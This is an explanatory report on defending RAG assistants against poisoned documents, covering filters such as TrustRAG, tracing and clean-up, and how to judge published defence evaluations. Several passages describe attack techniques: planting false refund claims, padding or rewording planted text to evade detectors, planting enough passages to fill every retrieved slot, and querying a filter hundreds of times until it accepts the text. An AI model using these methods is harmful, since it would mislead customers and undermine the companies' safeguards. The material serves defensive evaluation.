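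TrustRAG no longer looks like the best defence once the corpus contains more correct documents. On the original Natural Questions corpus, it wrongly removed 1% to 10% of clean passages during targeted attacks. After the researchers added five correct passages per question, this rose to between 78% and 98%. TrustRAG often removed all five retrieved passages even when all were clean. In the test of the instruction to refuse, accuracy was 76% with TrustRAG and 97% with no defence.

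The added passages probably contributed to this because they all began with the target question and so resembled a group of planted texts. Real collections contain similar groups, such as successive versions of a policy or the same answer in several help articles. Repeating the refund period in several official places makes poisoning harder but could also trigger TrustRAG's filter, so a company should test the two measures together.

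### Limiting what the model can do

Some attacks will get past every filter. The company can limit the damage by enforcing important rules in ordinary software, which doesn't follow instructions hidden in a forum post. For the refund assistant, a program could read the refund period from a reviewed database field and calculate the deadline, and the model would only explain the result. The assistant could request a refund, but the payment system would check the delivery date and refer large requests to a member of staff. The assistant could email only the address on the customer's order.

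Reminders in the prompt are much weaker than hard limits. For example, repeating the user's request after each tool call barely reduced VeriGrey's success rate. But hard limits control actions, not statements, so a customer who relies on a false promise of 37 days is still harmed even if the payment system later refuses the refund.

### Tracing a bad answer

If a customer complains that the assistant promised a refund after 35 days, the investigation starts with the log of that conversation. The log should contain the passages the model received, their sources and scores, the full prompt and the model version. It should store the text of each passage as well as a link, because the attacker may have deleted the post.

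To find the responsible passage, the investigator can repeat the question on an isolated copy and leave out one passage at a time. *RAGuard* automates this and gives each passage i a score:

Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔHᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and ΔHᵢ is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is removed. A high score means the passage had a large effect on the answer. With five passages, the method takes six model runs, one with all the passages and five that each leave out a different one.

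RAGuard uses these scores as a live filter and, in its main experiments, removed the highest-scoring passage for every question. That is risky when the documents are clean. If only one passage states the refund period, leaving it out will change the answer most, so the filter may remove it. In an investigation, this matters less because a person reads the passage before deciding what to do.

Leaving out one passage at a time can also miss duplicates. If two posts both claim 37 days, the answer may stay the same when only one is removed. The investigator should also test each passage alone and remove all passages by the same author at once. If the text that ranked first looks harmless and irrelevant, the investigator should next compare its vector's hash with the stored record.

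### Removing the entry and rebuilding

Before removing the post, the company should stop its indexing software from collecting it again. It should then look for other posts from the same account, similar texts and vectors, and anything that arrived at the same time. Staff can use the logs to find which other customers received answers based on these entries, and correct those answers.

The false claim may also have spread to cached answers, summaries, saved memories or the connections in a graph. The company can use provenance to trace these copies only if every derived item lists its source documents. It should delete each affected item, rebuild it from clean sources, and make sure restoring a backup later doesn't bring back the old version.

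If the attacker had write access to the store, deleting the known entries isn't enough, because there may be others. The company should close the access, replace its credentials and rebuild the index from reviewed documents. Rebuilding also removes deleted vectors that, as Liu and colleagues note, can remain recoverable. The tester should then repeat the original question and several rewordings to check that the answer has changed from "37 days" back to "30 days".

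### Costs and order of adoption

| Defence | Added delay per question | Clean answers at risk | Staff effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on actions | None for most questions; some requests wait for approval | Few | Writing rules and approving requests |
| Logs and tracing | Almost none | None | Protecting logs and practising removal |
| Source rules and waiting periods | Almost none | Questions that only excluded or very recent posts answer | Classifying sources and reviewing edits |
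| Screening at ingestion | None | Questions that rely on tables, codes or hidden descriptions | Reviewing blocked documents |
| Instruction detector | 0.3 to 0.4 seconds in Rai's tests | 2.6% flagged in Rai's tests | Reviewing alerts and retesting |
| TrustRAG | At least two extra model calls | Private facts and questions with many similar documents | Testing against clean duplicates |
| Contradiction graph | Up to 45 comparisons for ten passages | Cases where a correct update contradicts older pages | Checking the contradiction judge |
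| Isolate-then-aggregate | Ten model calls, which can run together, then one more | Questions that depend on one passage or on combining several | Setting groups and vote thresholds |

For the refund company, limits on actions and good logs should come first. They help against any kind of attack, including unknown ones, and rarely change a correct answer. Source rules and provenance should come next, because they stop the system from treating forum posts as policy and make clean-up possible. They take more staff time at the start but don't depend on guessing what an attacker's text will look like.

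The company can then remove hidden text and add an instruction detector for sources that outsiders can edit. Limiting the detector to those sources reduces delay and false alarms. Perplexity filtering is a lower priority because it misses readable attacks.

Voting and contradiction graphs suit questions with many independent sources, such as whether customers find a kettle noisy, but are poorly suited to a rule that appears in one policy document. TrustRAG draws on the model's own knowledge, so it suits an assistant that answers general questions better than one that answers from private agreements. The company should add any of these defences only if tests on its own documents show that the protection is worth the correct answers lost when no documents are poisoned.

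## Judging whether a defence works

Of the 118 defence studies that Liu and colleagues surveyed, 108 reported that their defence improved protection. Almost all the researchers tested their own defence against attacks they had set up themselves. In 72 of the studies, they gave single results without confidence intervals, repeated runs or significance tests, which raised serious concerns about statistical uncertainty. A company that wants to copy or buy one of these defences therefore has to judge how it was tested as well as the reported result.

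### Test data that give the answer away

A filter can score well by recognising how researchers wrote the planted texts. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, looked for such giveaways in the passages from the PoisonedRAG attack, which all start with the target question. They built a detector that does little more than search for that question. It caught every planted passage and wrongly flagged only 2.5% of clean ones.

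They then deleted the question from each passage and changed nothing else. The search still returned 93% of the passages for their target questions, so an attacker would lose little by making the same change. Several filters lost much more:

| Filter | Planted passages missed, question included | Planted passages missed, question deleted | Clean passages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the question | 0% | 88% | 2–3% |
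| RAGuard | 19% | 76% | 6–7% |
| RAGDefender | 5% | 17% | 3%, then 12% |
| TrustRAG, filtering stage | 0% | 7% | 15% |

This RAGuard is a different system from the leave-one-out method of the same name. It checks each passage for unnatural wording and unusual similarity to the question. Its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, so both its ranking and its decisions got worse.

TrustRAG's filter held up better because it looks for groups of similar passages, and PoisonedRAG plants five similar passages per question. Deleting the question from those passages still leaves them similar to each other. A filter with a high removal rate can also leave the model with no documents. When Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's published code on the top five search results, planted passages filled all five places for 86 of 100 questions, and the filter removed everything for 84 of the questions.

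Of 21 published evaluations examined, eight verifiably used PoisonedRAG passages that contained the target question, which can identify them as planted. These eight include RAG Security Bench and the evaluations of TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG. In another five, a different feature could identify the planted text, such as repetition up to ten times. In one of those five, every clean passage was 100 words long and the planted ones were mostly between 119 and 162, so a detector that only counted words would have had an AUROC of 0.999. Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report a false-positive rate at the threshold they used.

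A tester can check for both giveaways before running any filter. Containment is the share of planted texts that include the target question word for word. Length overlap is the share whose word count falls within the middle 90% of word counts for clean documents. If containment is 100% or length overlap is near zero, a near-perfect detection rate is no evidence that the filter can recognise planted texts without that giveaway. The filter may still stop attackers who copy a published method.

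The experiment was small, with 40 test questions per corpus, one retriever and no reranker. The corpora held 21,000 to 34,000 documents, and the shortened passages would probably rank lower in a corpus of millions. Only the general-knowledge corpus used the attack's original passages, and most of the filters, including RAGuard, were reimplementations. The two measures identified the corpora where filters looked near-perfect, but they predicted the wrong direction of change in 40 of 90 combinations of corpus, attack and filter. They are useful for finding a suspect test but can't predict how a particular filter will perform.

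### When the ranking is good but the threshold fails

A detector can rank poisoned texts above clean ones and still let through the poisoned texts that score below its threshold, which may be nearly all of them. In an invented example, the threshold is 0.5, and the attacker changes the poisoned texts between the two tests.

| | Poisoned texts score | Clean texts score | AUROC | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
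| First test | 0.98 and 0.95 | 0.03 and 0.01 | 1 | 0% |
| Second test | 0.20 and 0.15 | 0.03 and 0.01 | 1 | 100% |

Every poisoned text still outranks every clean one in the second test, so the AUROC stays at 1, but none reaches the threshold.

Kumar and Sahaym saw nearly the same thing in a detector they had trained. On a collection of medical abstracts, it caught every planted text and blocked no clean ones. The planted texts were much shorter than the abstracts, so the researchers padded them to normal length with words from clean abstracts in random order. The detector's AUROC was still 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of the padded texts at its normal threshold. The share of planted texts that reached the model rose from 0% to 94%.

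The detector had learned to treat short documents as suspicious, so padding made the planted texts look safe. Without document length among its inputs, the detector's miss rate fell from 98.8% to 2.6%.

A different threshold would also have helped. With a threshold that blocked 5% of clean documents, the original detector missed 32% of the padded texts. A company can choose such a threshold using only clean documents, before it has seen the attack, but it has to accept that some clean documents will be blocked.

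No threshold can help if the detector's scores don't separate poisoned texts from clean ones. When the researchers both padded the medical texts and removed the target questions, the AUROC fell to 0.503, about the same as guessing. These changes also weakened the attack, because the search returned only 18% of the texts. A more careful attack edited genuine passages to change only the target fact. The search returned 96% of those texts, and the detector missed all of them.

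The kind of padding also affects the result. A perplexity filter missed 36% of the planted texts when they were padded with ordinary sentences, because the fluent sentences diluted the unnatural ones, but it missed none when the padding was shuffled words. A tester who tried only one kind would have misjudged how length affects the filter.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose the refund assistant answers 10,000 questions a day and retrieves five chunks for each. A filter screens these 50,000 chunks, 10 of which are poisoned. If it blocks 90% of the poisoned chunks and 5% of the clean ones, it blocks 9 poisoned chunks and about 2,500 clean ones a day.

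The share of blocked chunks that are poisoned is called precision. If π is the share of all screened chunks that are poisoned, then:

precision = π × (1 − miss rate) / [π × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − π) × false-positive rate]

Here the precision is 9 / 2,509, or 0.36%, so staff would have to read about 279 blocked chunks to find each poisoned one. If the errors were independent, about 23% of questions would lose at least one clean chunk.

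The same filter would have a precision of 95% on a test set with equal numbers of clean and poisoned chunks. Its AUROC, miss rate and false-positive rate would be the same in both settings. At the assistant's real volume, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.018% for half of the blocked chunks to be poisoned. To show that the rate is that low, a tester would need to run the filter on about 17,000 independent clean chunks with no false alarms.

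If the filter simply drops the blocked chunks, customers may not notice as long as other chunks state the same policy. Reviewing 2,500 chunks a day by hand would be impractical.

Published tests rarely resemble these conditions. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors that look for attacks in agents' tool calls. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. In the paper's own tests, one detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every attack it caught. Its precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks.

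Clean test data therefore need to include difficult cases, such as legitimate instructions that look like injections. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors on harmless prompts about security and similar subjects. One detector had an F1 score of 0.988 on ordinary test data but wrongly flagged 31% of the difficult prompts taken from public collections and 48% of a second set that the researchers put together.

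They then retrained the detector with 419 more harmless examples. False alarms on their own set fell to 0.1%, but the rate on the public prompts stayed at 31%. A developer who tested only on examples like the new training data would have thought the problem was solved. Both sets contain a deliberately high share of difficult prompts, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary traffic.

A company can't safely copy a detector's threshold from a paper and apply it to a retrained model. When Shire and Kim trained the same detector five times, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although the detectors performed similarly at their own thresholds. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports detection at a 1% false-positive rate, which is closer to what a busy system needs, but acknowledges that choosing the threshold on the same clean data used for the test favours the detectors.

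Nobody knows in advance what share of chunks will be poisoned. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends calculating precision for a range of plausible attack rates. In its example, precision falls from 47.6% when attacks make up 1% of interactions to 8.3% when they make up 0.1%.

### Four matched runs

A defence can prevent some wrong answers and cause others. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) therefore ran every question four times, with clean documents and with poisoned ones, each with the defence off and on. The attacker's intended answer, the language model and its settings stayed the same across the four runs.

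The tests used 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from Natural Questions, mostly with Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. The table shows how many responses to HotpotQA questions contained the attacker's intended answer, with one planted passage per question. The defence was an adapted version of TrustRAG.

| Documents | Defence off | Defence on |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17 | 29 |
| Poisoned | 60 | 60 |

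The bottom row suggests that the defence did nothing. In fact, the intended answer disappeared from 20 responses and appeared in 20 others:

net reduction = prevented − introduced = 20 − 20 = 0

Counting only the 20 prevented cases would suggest that the defence stopped a third of the attacks. The true net effect could still be well above or below zero, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 12 answers worse to 13 better.

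The top row also helps readers avoid a misleading comparison. Poisoning adds 43 matches without the defence (60 − 17) and 31 with it (60 − 29). The whole difference comes from extra matches on clean documents, so the smaller increase doesn't show that the defence weakened the attack.

For the refund assistant, the tester needs to keep all four answers to each question rather than four totals, because the totals don't show whether the defence corrected the answer to question 3 but made the answer to question 8 wrong.

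### Repeating a claim or endorsing it

The counts above come from string matching, so they include any answers that mention the false claim only to reject it. Such answers become more common when a defence encourages the model to discuss conflicting evidence.

Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers that had changed in the TrustRAG test. They found that the defence had prevented 16 successful attacks and introduced 6, although there had appeared to be 20 of each. In the other 14 apparent new failures, the model mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting the planted evidence.

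They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether each answer endorsed the false claim. They gave it the question, the answer, the attacker's target and the correct answer, but did not indicate which defence was in use. It could reply "uncertain". The table gives results out of 100 with one planted passage per question.

| Defence | HotpotQA, string matches | HotpotQA, endorsed (uncertain) | Natural Questions, string matches | Natural Questions, endorsed (uncertain) |
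|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 (9) | 64 | 42 (11) |
| Adapted RobustRAG | 60 | 34 (13) | 42 | 20 (13) |
| Prompt urging caution | 72 | 61 (10) | 70 | 55 (13) |
| Adapted TrustRAG | 60 | 11 (10) | 46 | 7 (11) |

On Natural Questions, RobustRAG ranks first when answers are scored by string matching, but TrustRAG ranks first when they are scored by the judge. On HotpotQA, the same change in scoring takes TrustRAG from no net effect to a large one.

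The uncertain verdicts can't reverse that second result. Even if all 10 uncertain TrustRAG answers were endorsements and none of the 9 uncertain undefended answers were, there would be 21 endorsements with the defence and 35 without it. Readers couldn't make this check if a report counted uncertain answers as safe without saying so.

The prompt that told the model to be careful with unreliable evidence raised endorsements from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA. The cause is unclear. Although such a prompt costs almost nothing, a company should test it before adding it.

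String matching remains common. *DenialRAG*, a poisoning study from August 2026, still uses it to test five defences. The method takes little compute, is repeatable, and works reasonably well when answers are short.

#### Checking the judge

Model judges also make errors. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) reports that judges often misclassified legitimate one-word answers, such as "yes", as signs of an attack. For those tasks, the researchers matched whole words instead. Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that agreement between judges did not reliably indicate a correct verdict.

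People therefore need to check a sample. Dahal and Xiong labelled 100 answers themselves without seeing which defence had produced them, and deliberately included many difficult cases. The judge gave a definite verdict on endorsement for 69 answers, and its verdict matched theirs for 64 of those. Another 26 verdicts were uncertain, and the remaining 5 answers had no attacker's target to endorse.

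*ASPI* (2026) used a stronger check, in which three people rated each of 200 answers. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.905 between the judge and the human ratings and 0.775 among the three raters. The second figure helps readers judge how often the right label is open to dispute.

The judge in the TrustRAG test was much less useful for checking whether answers were correct. On 200 separate HotpotQA questions with clean documents, it gave no clear verdict on 147 of TrustRAG's answers. Exact comparison with a short reference answer didn't work either, because half of TrustRAG's answers were longer than 170 words. So TrustRAG made the model endorse fewer false claims, but the experiment does not show whether the model still gave the right answers. The refund company can avoid much of this problem by using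 test questions with definite answers, such as "30 days".

Evaluators should compare a few scored answers with the full output. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's software saved only the first line of RobustRAG's answers. As a result, it counted 23 matches instead of 60 with one planted passage, and 26 instead of 91 with five. The error would have made RobustRAG look like the best defence on HotpotQA when scored by string matching. Dahal and Xiong recovered the full answers from their logs without running the model again.

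### Finding the passage that caused the answer

An attacker's intended answer can appear for reasons unrelated to the attack. In the undefended HotpotQA test, 60 answers matched the attacker's intended answer, but 14 of those had also matched when all the documents were clean, so only 46 matches were new.

Dahal and Xiong then removed the planted passages and asked the questions again. They kept the remaining passages in the same order and did not fetch replacements, so nothing else in the prompt changed. The intended answer disappeared in 45 of the 46 new cases, which is good evidence that the planted passages had caused it.

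In a further control, they kept only one of the five planted passages per question at a time. A single passage was enough to reproduce the match in all 96 HotpotQA cases. A filter that removes four of the five can therefore have an 80% detection rate and still leave the answer unchanged.

Some attacks need a planted passage and a genuine one together. For example, a forum post could say that the company doubles its published refund period for members. The post contains no number, but combined with the 30-day policy it leads to an answer of 60 days. A tester can identify such a case with four prompts:

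| Policy included | Forum post included | Answer if the attack needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 60 days |
| Yes | No | 30 days |
| No | Yes | No period given |
| No | No | No period given |

Dahal and Xiong tried this kind of attack on 311 questions, and the intended answer appeared in 27 cases. Only 7 of those needed both passages, and in 17 the planted passage was enough by itself. With a 70-billion-parameter model, no case needed both. Such attacks seem rare, but they are worth a few tests if the filter examines each passage separately.

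### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that stops published attacks may fail once an attacker adapts to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes two prompting defences that let through about 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of attacks adapted to them. Liu and colleagues assessed 118 studies and had little concern about adaptive testing in only 48.

An attacker can adapt to a defence simply by planting more text. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that looked for an unusual gap between the retrieval scores of the passages. With one planted passage per question, it intercepted 59 of 60 successful attacks on HotpotQA. With five, it intercepted none of 96, because planted passages filled the top five results and there was no longer a gap between them and genuine ones. The AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.46, and even a threshold that blocked 20% of clean searches caught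 almost no attacks.

Kumar and Sahaym tested their own detector against an attacker with more help, who could submit each document up to 500 times, learn only whether the detector accepted it, and replace words until it did. The detector missed 97.7% of the resulting documents. The search returned the planted text for 87% of the questions, so a planted document got past the detector and reached the model for about 85% of them. For the attack to work, the altered text must also still make the false claim.

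The same documents got past TrustRAG's filter only 7% of the time, but the filter also blocked 49% of clean passages. The attacker had not adapted the documents to TrustRAG, so a better-prepared attacker could succeed at least 7% of the time.

The number of attempts also affects the result. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries but 66% at the largest number of queries tested. A claim that a defence "resists adaptive attacks" means little unless it states how many queries the attacker had.

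A failed adaptive attack is also weak evidence that a defence works unless the attack was strong. In the study of UK building rules, He first ran three adapted attacks with the defence switched off. None did better than the ordinary attack, and one produced no planted text for 40 of 72 targets. In a later test with only one layer of the defence switched on, two of the three attacks never faced the layer they were meant to evade.

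For the refund assistant, the tester could read the filter's documentation, submit up to 500 versions of the forum post to an isolated copy, and see which ones it accepts. The report should give the number of attempts alongside the results.

### A checklist for reading a defence claim

Suppose a vendor tells the refund company that its filter has an AUROC of 0.99 and stops 95% of poisoning attacks. The company could ask:

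| Question | What a good answer includes |
|---|---|
| How did you write the planted texts? | Texts of normal length, some without the target question, planted singly as well as in groups |
| How did you choose the threshold? | A choice made before the test, using separate clean documents |
| What happens at that threshold? | The miss rate and false-positive rate, with the number of documents behind each |
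| How many false alarms would we get each day? | An estimate for the company's own volume and several possible attack rates |
| What changed in the answers? | All four runs, with prevented and introduced failures counted separately |
| How did you decide that an attack had succeeded? | Endorsement rather than mention, a separate count of uncertain cases and a human check |
| Did the planted text cause the answer? | A repeat of the successful attacks with the planted text removed |
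| Did the attacker know about the filter? | The number of attempts, and proof that the adapted attack works with the filter off |
| Who ran the test? | Someone other than the developer, with confidence intervals |

If the vendor can't answer the questions about false alarms, the company can find out for itself without planting anything. It can run the filter on its own clean documents and a week of ordinary questions, then read what the filter blocks.
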